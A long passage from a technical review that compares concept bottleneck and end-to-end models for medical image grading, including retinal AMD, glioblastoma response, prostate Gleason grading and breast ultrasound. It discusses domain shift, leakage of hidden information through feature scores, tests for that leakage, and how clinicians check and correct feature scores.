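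The corrected figure of 0.885 doesn't show that scoring features first is more accurate than predicting the grade directly, because it combines the model with a radiologist's reading of the features, while the baseline worked alone. A fair comparison would give the baseline the same radiologist's help, perhaps by averaging its probability with her suspicion rating. The paper's abstract gives the gain from corrections as 0.876 to 0.885, but in the results table 0.876 is the baseline's result at the stricter threshold. All the women came from one registry in Hawaii and the Pacific Islands, and the paper has no test on outside data.

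### A published rule that needs more than the scan

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour, and doctors judge whether treatment is working by comparing MRI scans taken weeks or months apart. The RANO criteria classify the outcome as complete response, partial response, stable disease or progressive disease. In the current version, a tumour counts as progressive if its volume has grown by at least 40%, the product of its two largest perpendicular diameters has grown by at least 25%, or a new lesion has appeared. Since rules seem to define the grade, a two-stage model should do well on it.

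Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared the two approaches on 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients. Their model estimates the tumour's size on both scans and computes the percentage changes by formula. A small network then picks the category from these changes, the time between the scans and any new lesion. The model's macro F1 was 0.477, compared with 0.500, 0.505 and 0.616 for three published models that predict the category directly.

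The gap to the first two is well within the noise, because TRACE's own score ranged from about 0.36 to 0.70 depending on which fifth of the patients it was tested on. The gap to 0.616 is harder to dismiss as noise. The comparison is also loose because the figures for the direct models come from earlier papers, one of them by way of another team's replication. Tarek and colleagues also kept whichever version of TRACE did best on the held-out patients and seem to have reported its score on those same patients, which would inflate that score.

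Tarek and colleagues' most informative result came from applying the RANO thresholds to the true feature values, with no model involved. The macro F1 was only 0.346, and the rule found none of the 26 complete responses and missed 41% of the progressive cases. They suggest that the doctors who assigned the categories also weighed steroid treatment, the patient's condition and disease that can't be measured on a scan. The "true" sizes came from outlines drawn by software, so some of the shortfall may be measurement error. Either way, the published rule applied to perfect feature scores would have been much less accurate than a model that learned from the doctors' decisions.

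Thresholds can also turn a small measurement error into a wrong grade. If a tumour grows from 10 to 13.5 cubic centimetres, the rise is 35%, which counts as stable. If the model measures the earlier tumour as 9, the rise becomes 50%, which counts as progressive. When Tarek and colleagues applied the thresholds to TRACE's estimates, the macro F1 fell to 0.238, even though TRACE had received the software's tumour outlines as input.

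TRACE did better than the bare rule because its last step is learned. That step also receives unnamed numbers that accompany each size estimate, and Tarek and colleagues acknowledge that these may carry information beyond the size. Replacing up to eight feature scores with their true values gave an average macro F1 of 0.576 when the most helpful corrections came first, but 0.392 in random order, which is worse than making no corrections. The researchers worked out the helpful order from the correct answers for the same patients, which a clinician wouldn't have.

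### Prostate grades learned from existing reports

Pathologists combine the Gleason patterns in a prostate biopsy into one of five grade groups. Prostate grading suits end-to-end models because hospitals already hold thousands of biopsies with the grade group written in the report, while feature labels take pathologists hours of extra work.

*Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes the PANDA challenge, a 2020 competition in which 1,010 teams trained programs on 10,616 digitised biopsies. Most of the leading teams, including the winner, ran a network over small patches from each slide and combined the results to predict the grade group for the whole slide, which requires no outlines of glands or tumours. Within ten days of the start, one team's quadratic weighted kappa against expert pathologists had passed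 0.90.

The organisers then ran the programs of 15 teams themselves, on slides that the teams had never seen.

| Test slides | Average kappa | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity for cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two centres as the training slides | 0.931 | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| United States | 0.862 | 98.6% | 75.2% |
| Sweden, prepared and scanned in a different laboratory | 0.868 | 97.7% | 84.3% |

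On part of the American set, the programs agreed with the experts about as well as 20 general pathologists did (kappa 0.828 against 0.820). The programs missed fewer cancers than the pathologists (1.9% against 7.3%), but the typical program's specificity was 75%, compared with 95% for the typical pathologist. Bulten and colleagues think the main cause is that the teams set their thresholds on European slides, and they suggest recalibrating on local ones.

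The false alarms were mostly benign biopsies that the programs put in the lowest cancer group. A pathologist who receives such a grade from an end-to-end program has no gland scores to dispute and has to read the slide from scratch. Still, PANDA shows that a model doesn't need two stages to predict a grade defined by a rule. With enough graded slides, a network can learn the rule and the features together without anyone specifying them.

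### New scanners and new hospitals

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a survey, reports that medical imaging models often fail when the hospital, scanner or patients change. Two-stage models have a clear advantage here because a developer can retrain one stage and keep the other.

De Fauw and colleagues tested their system on images from a Heidelberg scanner, which have higher contrast than those from the Topcon scanner they had trained on. At first the system was wrong about 46.6% of 116 patients. Its first stage mislabeled the sharper structures as extra layers of the retina, and the five copies of the network produced very different maps, which would have warned a clinician of a problem. Specialists then outlined tissues in 152 Heidelberg scans, and the team retrained only the first stage, using scans from both machines. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients.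 With so few patients the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, but five retina specialists who also had photographs and clinical notes each made between two and four errors on the same patients.

A Zeiss scanner caused fewer problems. The error rate on 61 scans fell from 16.4% (ten errors) before any retraining to 9.8% (six errors) after the team added six outlined scans.

Adapting to the new scanner required no new scans with known referral decisions, whereas the original training had used 14,884. An end-to-end network would have needed some, but the number is unknown because De Fauw and colleagues tested theirs only on Topcon scans. The approach also works only when the new scanner changes how the tissue looks. If the same finding meant something different in a new group of patients, the second stage would need retraining instead.

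Scoring named features first might also keep a model from relying on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, such as robins against the sky, and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end model misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint two-stage model 48.2%. A feature such as a red wing occurs in several species, and therefore on several backgrounds, so the background predicts the feature less well than it predicts the species.

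Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024), ran a harsher version of this test on chest x-rays and skin photographs. In one dataset, all the positive training cases came from a hospital in one city and all the negative ones from a hospital in another, and the test set reversed the pairing. A model that learned to recognise the hospital would do very well in training and fail on the test set. Other datasets used the same reversal with age, sex, race or body position in place of the hospital.

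Their two-stage model, KnoBo, uses 150 yes-or-no questions that a language model drew from medical papers, such as whether an x-ray has ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch in the lung). A probe predicts the answer to each question from the internal numbers of a fixed network, and a weighted sum of the answers gives the diagnosis. Unlike the probes in Koh and colleagues' test, these probes determine the output. The table gives average accuracy for KnoBo, an ordinary end-to-end network, and an end-to-end network also trained on KnoBo's feature labels.

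| Images and model | Pairing as in training | Pairing reversed | Ordinary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays, end-to-end | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% |
| Chest x-rays, end-to-end with feature labels | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% |
| Chest x-rays, KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% |
| Skin, end-to-end | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Skin, end-to-end with feature labels | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| Skin, KnoBo | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

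KnoBo's advantage under reversal is large, but its 58.8% on the chest x-rays was not much better than guessing, which would score 50% because the reversed tests had equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The network with feature labels scored nearly as well on the x-rays, so most of the gain there came from the labels and only a little from making the diagnosis depend on the labeled features. On the skin images, that dependence added another 11 points.

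On ordinary skin photographs, KnoBo scored six points lower than the end-to-end network. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of skin photographs with good descriptions, since they had to generate their descriptions with a language model. Some of the questions may also not be answerable from an image. Two medical students rated how easily a reader could verify the chest x-ray questions in the image, and the average was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 4.

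Real equipment changes are usually milder than a reversed pairing. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) reports how well a network that grades prostate tissue from named features agreed with one pathologist on images from three scanners. Kappa was 0.812 for a Grundium scanner and 0.804 for a Leica, but 0.660 for a Hamamatsu. A comparison network using unnamed features also did worse on the Hamamatsu images, and in more of the comparisons. Named features seem to have reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

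End-to-end training doesn't always make a model fragile. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) tested GleasonAI on samples from five periods. Its agreement with pathologists stayed steady, but agreement declined on older samples for two models built on fixed, general-purpose pathology networks. When a two-stage model fails on outside images, a clinician's corrections may not help. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* notes that corrections on such images often require specialist knowledge and don't consistently improve accuracy.

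### When features cost accuracy and when they save data

Koh and colleagues found that a two-stage model trained on about a quarter of the knee x-rays matched the accuracy of an end-to-end model trained on all of them. They found no similar reduction in the training data needed to classify birds.

They also worked out a simple case in which the saving can be calculated. Suppose d numbers describe each image, each of k features is a weighted sum of those numbers plus some random noise, and the grade is a weighted sum of the features plus some more noise. Both models are plain linear regressions, and the two stages train independently. Excess error is the error beyond what the best possible model would make. As the number of training images grows very large,

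excess error of two-stage model / excess error of end-to-end model ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² is the variance of the noise in the features and σ_Y² that of the noise in the grade. With 10 features, 1,000 image numbers, clean features (σ_C² = 0.1) and noisy grades (σ_Y² = 1), the ratio is at most 0.11 / 1.1, or 0.10. In a regression like this, excess error shrinks in proportion to the number of images, so the two-stage model would need about a tenth as many. If the noise is the other way round, the ratio is 0.91 and the saving almost disappears. Features that clinicians label inconsistently, like compressed glands in prostate tissue, would be closer to the second case.

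When there are fewer features than image numbers, the ratio can never exceed 1, so in this simple case a two-stage model can't do worse than a direct one. This assumes that the image affects the grade only through the listed features. The assumption is false for cancer. It is also false for the RANO categories, because the doctors used information that isn't in the scan. In these cases a short list of features can reduce accuracy, and so can a long one if each score adds errors, as with the birds.

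Training on fewer images can also take more labeling work. Each of Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays needed ten feature labels and a grade, so training on 250 x-rays takes 2,750 labels, while training on 1,000 with grades alone takes 1,000. Koh and colleagues argue that the extra labeling can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new image may require an invasive procedure and a doctor who is already looking at an image can add a few labels with little extra effort.

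*Current Architectural and Developmental Approaches in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) describes DeepDx Prostate, which labels each small region of a prostate biopsy slide as non-cancerous or as a Gleason pattern and calculates the score from the proportions. It was trained on 1,133 annotated slides, about a tenth as many as in PANDA, and reached a kappa of 0.907 on 700 cases. PANDA's kappa of 0.931 is also high, but the two aren't comparable because the slides and pathologists were different. A hospital with ten thousand graded biopsies and no annotations can expect an accurate end-to-end model with almost no further labelling, so it would pay for feature labels mainly to make the grades checkable. A clinic with a few hundred scans of a rarer disease, and specialists who agree on its signs, is more likely to gain accuracy from the features as well.

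## Testing whether a feature score measures what it is named after

The fourth premise of the transparency argument is that each feature score behind a grade measures the feature it is named after. Higher accuracy doesn't show that this is true, and a "large drusen" score can fail to measure large drusen in three ways.

| Failure | Example | What an ophthalmologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| The score is wrong | The score is high, but the eye has only medium drusen | A mistake, if she compares the score with the photograph |
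| The score is right for the wrong reason | The eye has large drusen, but the score is high because of another part of the retina, a finding that often accompanies drusen, or the type of camera | A correct score, until she uses the model on eyes where the other cue and the drusen don't go together |
| The score carries extra information | The eye has large drusen and the score responds to them, but its exact value also varies with bleeding in the same eye | A correct score, next to a grade that the score doesn't explain |

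Extra information about the grade is leakage, and it takes the most explaining.

### Two eyes with the same feature and different grades

Suppose a developer trains a two-stage model to grade eyes as intermediate or late AMD, and the first stage scores only one feature, large drusen. In late AMD, blood or scar tissue can cover some of the drusen, so the first stage gives those eyes a lower probability of large drusen, though still well above one half. The training set has 200 eyes, all with large drusen. Of the 100 eyes with a probability near 0.93, 5 have late AMD, and of the 100 with a probability near 0.71, 60 have it.

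If the second stage receives the probabilities, it learns to answer "intermediate" at 0.93 and "late" at 0.71, which is right for 95 + 60 = 155 eyes. If it receives only "large drusen: yes", it can't separate the two groups, so its best option is to answer "intermediate" every time, which is right for 135 eyes. Leakage raises the accuracy from 67.5% to 77.5%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will prefer the leaking model.

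An ophthalmologist runs the model on two new eyes. The screen shows "large drusen" for both, and both photographs do show them, but the model grades the eye with a drusen score of 0.93 as intermediate and the eye with a score of 0.71 as late. The second stage has in effect learned that weaker evidence of drusen means worse disease, which makes no medical sense. If she confirms the drusen in the second eye by changing its score to 1, its grade improves to intermediate, even though she agreed with the model.

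Training both stages together makes the problem worse, because the first stage then learns to produce the 0.71 that helps the second stage. Lowering the probability for a late eye from 0.93 to 0.71 raises the cross-entropy penalty for that feature from 0.07 to 0.34. But if the lower value allows the second stage to raise its probability of "late" from 0.33 to 0.60, the penalty for the grade falls by about 0.6. The total penalty falls, so training favours the change. The feature reading is still "yes", so its accuracy stays at 100%.

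### The experiments that found leakage

An experiment on handwritten digits showed that leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether a digit was odd or even from two features, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both features was always "no" and a second stage using those values could only guess. A second stage using the predicted probabilities was right 69% of the time. A probability reflects how close an image is to the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and a 9 is usually closer than a 0. The second stage could use those distances even though the first stage wasn't trained to tell odd from even.

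Their other experiment left a feature off the list. They generated data with three unrelated yes-or-no features, and the correct answer was "yes" if at least two were present. The best possible AUC from the true values of only two features is 0.875, because two features settle the answer when they agree but leave "yes" and "no" equally likely when they differ. A jointly trained model with only those two features on its list had an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing feature with an AUC of about 0.75, although the features were unrelated.

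Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found something similar on the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained models with just one feature at a time, for each of the ten features.

| Source of the single feature | RMSE of the knee grade, best to worst feature |
|---|---|
| Radiologists' value | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Model, stages trained independently | 0.58 to 0.79 |
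| Model, first stage trained before the second | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| Model, stages trained jointly | 0.44 to 0.50 |

A jointly trained model that estimated only one feature graded knees better than a model using the true value of that feature, and almost as well as the jointly trained model with all ten (0.42). Its estimate must have carried information from the rest of the x-ray. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as claimed, but the digit results show that training the first stage independently isn't enough if the second stage learns from the first stage's probabilities.

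Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a second stage trained only on true yes-or-no values, so it cannot learn to associate a particular probability, such as 0.71, with a grade. When the first stage gives a probability of 0.71, the model predicts the grade once with "yes" and once with "no", then averages the two results with weights of 71% and 29%. In the example of the two eyes, the second stage might learn that late AMD occurs in 33% of eyes with large drusen and 3% of eyes without. The eye at 0.93 then gets a 31% chance of late AMD and the eye at 0.71 gets 24%. The results still differ, but the eye more likely to have large drusen gets the higher chance of late AMD, as a reader would expect.

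They compared the approaches on the bird photographs, and counted a photograph's features as right only if all 112 were.

| Second stage receives | Photographs with every feature right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no values | 68.0% | 79.5% |
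| Yes-or-no values, each predicted with the help of earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the model named the right species for 82% of the photographs but got every feature right for only one in a thousand. Koh and colleagues, who used the same λ, reported the average accuracy per feature, and by that measure their joint model looked as good as the others. Leakage does not explain all of the gaps in the table. Like the yes-or-no model, the model in the first row trained its feature scores without regard to the species, yet it did much worse on features. Havasi and colleagues trained the yes-or-no models for at least 150 passes through the data and the others for 60, which may explain some of this difference.

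### Why training on feature labels doesn't prevent it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to the training penalty, which requires the feature to be recoverable from its score but does not limit what else the score contains. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the penalty.

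They chose properties that were not on the feature list and measured how much of the uncertainty about them the model's internal scores removed, beyond what the listed features already removed. On pictures of a robot arm holding an object, the figure was 35% for an end-to-end model and 28% for a concept bottleneck model. On generated scenes of coloured shapes, the figures were 46% and 18%. The scores even held some information about properties irrelevant to the answer, such as the viewing angle.

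The proposed remedy adds a penalty that pulls every score towards a fixed value for its feature, so that all eyes with large drusen would get about the same number. At its strongest setting, the penalty removed all the extra information from the scores for both sets of simple pictures. Final accuracy then fell from 99.9% to 24.9% on the robot arm and from 100% to 30.1% on the shapes, so most of it had come from information that wasn't on the list of features.

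The penalty worked much less well on photographs. On the birds, it cut the extra information only from 3.8% to 2.4%, and species accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. On a collection of small everyday photographs, the extra information still removed 17.6% of the uncertainty, against 18.5% without the penalty. Medical images are probably closer to photographs than to coloured shapes, so a developer shouldn't assume that the penalty has worked without measuring.

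### Accuracy for each feature

The easiest test is to compare each score with experts' labels, feature by feature. Developers should do this first because it finds scores that are plainly wrong, but it doesn't detect leakage. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments on photographs, the strongest penalty changed feature accuracy by at most half a point, while the extra information and the accuracy of the answer changed by several times that.

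The test can also miss a wrong score if the developer picks a convenient unit. Han and Kim describe an earlier version of their heart ultrasound model, which computes ejection fraction from two volumes. They had added a penalty for errors in the ratio of the two volumes, thinking it would tie the scores to real volumes. But that ratio is 1 minus the ejection fraction, so the new penalty repeated one the model already had. The feature error, measured as a ratio, stayed low throughout training even though the volumes were never in millilitres.

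The scores lost their meaning without any leakage, since a fixed formula with two inputs has no room for hidden information. When Han and Kim trained on the ejection fraction alone, the predicted volumes after the beat had a correlation of 0.63 with the true ones, so some of the ordering survived, but they varied by only 0.1 millilitres from patient to patient instead of 35.7. Reporting only correlations would have made that score look usable. Even after training in millilitres, the predicted full volumes varied only about half as much as the real ones (22.5 against 45.7). This would make a badly enlarged heart look closer to normal, and cardiologists use the full volume as a finding in its own right.

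Han and Kim also ran a check based on knowledge of the feature. A heart must be full before it empties, and the moment the model identified as fullest came before the one it identified as emptiest in 97.7% of the videos. Checks like this take little effort, and most features allow one. For example, the outline of a large druse should be larger than that of a medium one.

### Rounding the scores before the second stage

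To test for leakage, a developer can round each probability to yes or no and measure how much less accurate the grades become. The displayed features stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing information that the display didn't show.

*Measuring What Matters* describes this test on generated pictures of robots, where known body parts determine the correct answer. The researchers rounded some of each model's own answers and fed them back to it. They compared models trained on correct feature labels with models trained on labels from software, which some developers use to save experts' time.

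| Source of the features | Change after rounding the model's own answers | Change after entering the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list and labels | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| Nearly correct list, labels from an image-text program | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
| List written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Single words chosen by an image-text program | −5.2 points | −5.2 points |

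The figures are for an ordinary two-stage model and cover only the robots whose scores the researchers changed. Where software had supplied the features or their labels, rounding the scores did most or all of the damage that substituting the true values did, so the models had been relying on the exact numbers.

The same thing happened with real skin photographs, where two models had similar accuracy on melanoma until researchers corrected their feature scores. A two-stage model trained on clinicians' labels for seven features improved from 69.0% to 83.8% when the researchers entered the true values. A model trained on automatic labels fell from 69.7% to 60.0% when they corrected up to two features.

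Rounding removes genuine uncertainty as well as leakage, and losing that uncertainty may account for some of the drop in accuracy. A small drop isn't conclusive either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no features still captured a good deal about handwritten digits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases, and many feature lists are longer than that.

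*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a more targeted test. The developer ranks the features by how strongly their true values correlate with the grade, then trains two simple classifiers to predict the grade from the weakest features, one using their true values and the other using the model's scores. If the true values don't help predict the grade, the model's scores shouldn't either. In the digit experiment, the features "is a 4" and "is a 5" gave 50% with true values and 69% with the model's scores.

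Neither comparison can detect a score that is right for the wrong reason. A "large drusen" score that responds to the camera can round to the same "yes" as one that responds to drusen.

### Hiding or editing the relevant region

If a score responds to drusen, covering the drusen should lower it, and covering an equal area of healthy retina should not. Suppose a developer paints over the drusen with texture from the surrounding retina. If the score drops from 0.90 to 0.20, it depends on that area. If it drops only to 0.85, it depends mostly on something else.

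Developers have long known that this can happen. Margeloiu and colleagues cite a program that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, because snow was common in the training pictures of only one of the two animals. They used saliency maps to look for a similar problem in bird features. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" left out the legs, even in photographs where the model had scored the feature correctly. Independent training made no difference. They weren't sure the model was at fault, because they thought saliency methods might be poorly suited to the task. Hiding a region of the image avoids part of that doubt, because the developer observes the effect on the score instead of interpreting a map.

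But the network learned from photographs without painted patches, so its score may drop because the picture looks odd. A more careful method is to edit the image so that it still looks real. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on skin photographs and chest x-rays. A generator is a program that produces realistic images from strings of numbers. The researchers' model, GenCBM, converts each image into such numbers and computes the feature scores from them.

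To locate a feature, they shift the numbers in the direction that raises or lowers its score, generate the altered images at several strengths, and mark the pixels that change most. They keep only the pixels marked in at least five of the altered images. They use several strengths because a large shift also changes related features, and a small one may change nothing visible.

GenCBM's average F1 for the features was 63% on skin photographs, level with a model trained on areas marked by dermatologists, and 39% on chest x-rays, level with an ordinary concept bottleneck model. So even a well-placed mark on an x-ray may be for a feature that isn't present. Fang and colleagues judged the placement by eye from a few examples. The skin photographs came with marked areas, so measuring how much GenCBM's marks overlapped them would have been much better evidence.

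Hiding and editing work poorly when findings occupy the same place. A breast mass with a spiky edge usually also has an irregular shape. Covering the mass removes both, so the "spiky edge" score will fall even if it actually measures shape. These methods also don't suit features that spread over most of the image, because hiding the feature leaves almost nothing to score.

### Comparing marked areas with an expert's

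Some models produce a map for each feature, and a developer can check how much of the map lies where an expert would look. Tonmoy and colleagues trained their breast ultrasound model to keep its maps in those areas, using the penalty mentioned earlier for evidence from the wrong part of the image. The map for each of the model's 16 features is a 14 by 14 grid over the scan. The feature score is the average of the strongest quarter of the cells, and a weighted sum of the feature scores gives the diagnosis.

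The expert's outline of the mass defines two zones. Features of shape, edge and brightness belong inside the outline, with a small allowance for error. Features of the tissue behind the mass belong in a band just below it. The band is as tall as the mass, within set limits. The researchers compared the model with an otherwise similar one that had no location penalty.

| Measure on held-out patients | No location penalty | With location penalty |
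|---|---|---|
| Mass features: share of activation inside the outline | 15% | 82% |
| Mass features: strongest cell inside the outline | 21% | 92% |
| Tissue behind the mass: share of activation inside the band | 10% | 59% |
| Tissue behind the mass: strongest cell inside the band | 9% | 66% |

The first column is the best evidence here of scores that are right for the wrong reason. That model had an AUC of 0.869 for cancer, but its strongest evidence for the shape or edge of a mass was usually outside the mass. The 15% might exaggerate the problem, because weak activation adds up over a large background, but this doesn't affect the position of the strongest cell.

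The second column is harder to interpret. The training penalty includes the share of activation outside the zone, so the model was trained to improve the same quantity that the test measures. It also improved on new patients, which shows that it can find the mass. The result doesn't show whether the "spiky edge" score measures spikiness, because shape, edge and brightness all share one zone. If the model had exchanged the shape and edge maps, the table would look the same. A cell inside the outline can also reflect a much wider part of the scan, since each cell in a deep layer of a network combines information from many surrounding pixels.

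The zones don't need to be drawn carefully. Tonmoy and colleagues shrank the training outlines step by step and tested against the original ones. When the outlines were so small that their Dice overlap with the originals was 0.64, 84% of the activation for mass features still fell in the right place, and the average feature AUC was 0.751 instead of 0.771. They report that mild shrinking did little harm to the diagnosis, but the diagnostic AUC was lowest at the mildest step, where it fell from 0.892 to 0.853. It then recovered with further shrinking, so the drop looks like noise.

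The comparison is stricter when experts have outlined each feature separately. Pathologists did so for GleasonXAI, and its maps of single features agreed with their outlines far less than its maps of Gleason patterns did. Nahiduzzaman, Ma and others who train with few feature labels have no such outlines.

### Splitting the results by scanner

A score can also depend on the camera. Suppose a hospital clinic takes 100 photographs with camera A, 80 of which show large drusen, and a screening service takes 100 with camera B, 20 of which show them. A "large drusen" score that depended only on the camera would be high for every photograph from camera A and low for every one from camera B. Across all 200 photographs it would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 80% and an AUC of 0.80. Within either camera's photographs its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

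The test is to compute each feature's accuracy separately for each scanner, and for each hospital if there are enough images. De Fauw and colleagues' retinal system failed on a new scanner because its first stage mislabelled tissue, and splitting the results by scanner located the fault at once. Many papers lack the data for this test. Han and Kim, for example, used videos from a single institution and state that other scanners remain untested.

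They also found that equipment could affect a measurement even when the model uses the right part of the image. In a separate set of heart recordings, one pixel covered anywhere from 0.011 to 0.061 centimetres, so a chamber 100 pixels long could measure anywhere from 1.1 to 6.1 centimetres. Resizing all the videos to one grid for the network discards this scale. Han and Kim suggest that this might be why their predicted volumes vary too little, but they haven't tested it. Any feature with a size threshold in physical units, such as large drusen, could have the same problem if cameras magnify differently.

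Splitting the test images by scanner reveals only cues that differ between scanners. Older patients have more drusen at every hospital, so a drusen score that responded to signs of age would still seem to work on every camera. The developer would need to split by age as well, and the groups soon become too small to test a rare feature reliably.

### A fixed rule on rounded scores

Defenders of two-stage models can reply that leakage is avoidable. DeepSeeNet trains each network on its own feature, rounds every reading to a category and adds up the points by a published rule. Eyes with readings of 0.93 and 0.71 for large drusen both get one point. There is no second stage that could learn which grades tend to accompany a reading of 0.71. Even if the pattern of rounded readings carried hidden information, the sum could not use it.

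This reply is right for a grade defined by a rule, and using a fixed rule can also protect a model from errors in the training grades. *Measuring What Matters* includes a model that decides whether a finished Sudoku is valid by checking 27 features (nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks). The researchers deliberately gave up to 30% of the training boards the wrong verdict. An end-to-end network lost about 20 points of accuracy, and a two-stage model with a learned second stage lost about five. A two-stage model with the known rule lost none because it never used the verdicts.

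However, the rule does not help when scores are wrong, and one false alarm makes a valid Sudoku board look invalid. On clear images, the Sudoku model classified 97.5% of features correctly but got at least one wrong on a quarter of the boards. On blurred images, it classified 92.3% correctly and got at least one wrong on 59% of the boards.

A fixed rule also needs labels for each feature. Suppose a developer trained the drusen and pigment networks only on the total AREDS score. For patients with no medium drusen, that score is the number of eyes with large drusen plus the number with pigment changes. If the "drusen" output detected pigment and the "pigment" output detected drusen, these patients' totals would stay the same. The training penalty could not distinguish the two arrangements, just as Han and Kim's could not distinguish 120 millilitres from 1.8. DeepSeeNet avoids this only because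 Peng and colleagues trained each network on labels for its own feature.

Rounding also does not correct a score that is right for the wrong reason. If the drusen network responded partly to the camera, it would add a readable point to the wrong eyes whenever a hospital changed its cameras.

How much accuracy rounding loses depends on the list of features. Almudévar and colleagues used simple pictures and a list that left out something important. Two models that pass on only yes-or-no decisions scored 24% and 30%, compared with nearly 100% for the models that leak. When the list is complete, the loss can disappear. Havasi and colleagues tested an early warning score for hospital patients, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs much as the AREDS scale does for retinal findings. Yes-or-no features gave the right total 46.6% of the time, and the best leaking model did so 48.0% of the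 time. When the model predicted each feature using the ones before it, which let it learn which findings go together, yes-or-no features reached 48.5%.

Breast cancer has no published rule for deriving the grade from the features, so a developer who wants to block leakage has to train a second stage on radiologists' true feature values. This loses some accuracy if the list of features is short. The developer still has to test whether the spiky-edge score responds to the edge.

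## How clinicians check and correct the feature scores

Even a "large drusen" score that does measure drusen helps the patient only if someone compares it with the photograph. The last premise of the transparency argument is that clinicians will make this comparison, notice wrong scores and correct them. The early evidence came from programs that made perfect corrections automatically. Studies of real clinicians are newer, and few of them separate the effect of showing the feature scores from the effect of showing any model answer.

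### One correction on the AREDS scale

Suppose a 70-year-old patient has large drusen in both eyes and a pigmentary abnormality in the right eye, but DeepSeeNet misreads the drusen in the left eye as medium. The right eye earns two points and the left eye none, so the model reports a score of 2, which corresponds to an 11.8% five-year risk of late AMD. The ophthalmologist opens the left photograph and sees that the largest druse is wider than the vein at the edge of the optic disc, so she changes "medium" to "large". The code recalculates the score as 3, and the estimated risk rises to 25.9%.

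The correction took her a few seconds and didn't require retraining the network. But it helped only because she was right, which can't be assumed. In Peng and colleagues' test, DeepSeeNet judged drusen size more accurately than the retinal specialists did, so when only one of them was right, it was more often the model. A specialist who overrode the model at every disagreement would end up with her own readings and be almost five percentage points less accurate than the model.

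For late AMD, by contrast, the specialists missed fewer of the affected eyes than the model did. On these results, overriding the model is likely to improve the scores for late AMD but worsen them for drusen size, unless the clinician can tell which of her disagreements to trust.

### Corrections made by a program

In 2020, Koh and colleagues simulated corrections on knee x-rays. A program replaced one of the model's ten feature scores with the true value from the dataset, recomputed the grade, and went on to the next feature. Correcting two features cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. If every error were exactly one grade, the model would misgrade about 9 knees in 100 instead of at least 16.

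Replacing predicted feature scores with true values doesn't improve every model's grades. It made them slightly worse in the version that Koh and colleagues trained mainly for the grade, because that model's second stage had learned to work with scores that only loosely matched the named findings.

Unlike a clinician, the program also never got tired, made a mistake or skipped a feature. The true values came from radiologists who had read the x-rays for a research dataset without seeing a model's answer. Most of the values came from a single radiologist, while the reference grade was a consensus. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but add that careful studies with people would be needed to find out. The hint is reasonable, but a radiologist who has already seen that the model found no bone spur may read the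 x-ray differently.

The simulation favoured the model even more on the bird photographs. The program corrected related features together, so one question about wing colour settled red, black and every other colour at once, and it skipped parts of the bird that weren't visible. It still had to correct several groups before accuracy rose much, partly because it picked the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the species in question. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never misjudge a feature.

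### Which score to check first

A clinician with time to check only one score should check the one most likely to affect the grade. For knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used a separate set of images to work out one order for checking the scores, then followed it for every patient. They left open whether a model should instead choose which score to check for each image by estimating which answer would be most informative.

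On the AREDS scale, for example, suppose the model has given the 70-year-old a score of 3. It is 55% sure that the drusen in her left eye are large (otherwise medium) and 90% sure of the pigmentary abnormality in her right eye. Checking the drusen has a 45% chance of changing the score and checking the pigment has a 10% chance, so the clinician would check the drusen first. If the model also puts the chance of late AMD at 2%, this method would leave late AMD until last, even though the patient could lose her sight if it is missed. The order therefore has to account for the harm of each mistake as well as its probability. The probabilities also have to be accurate, because a wrong reading given with 99% confidence would never reach the top of the list.

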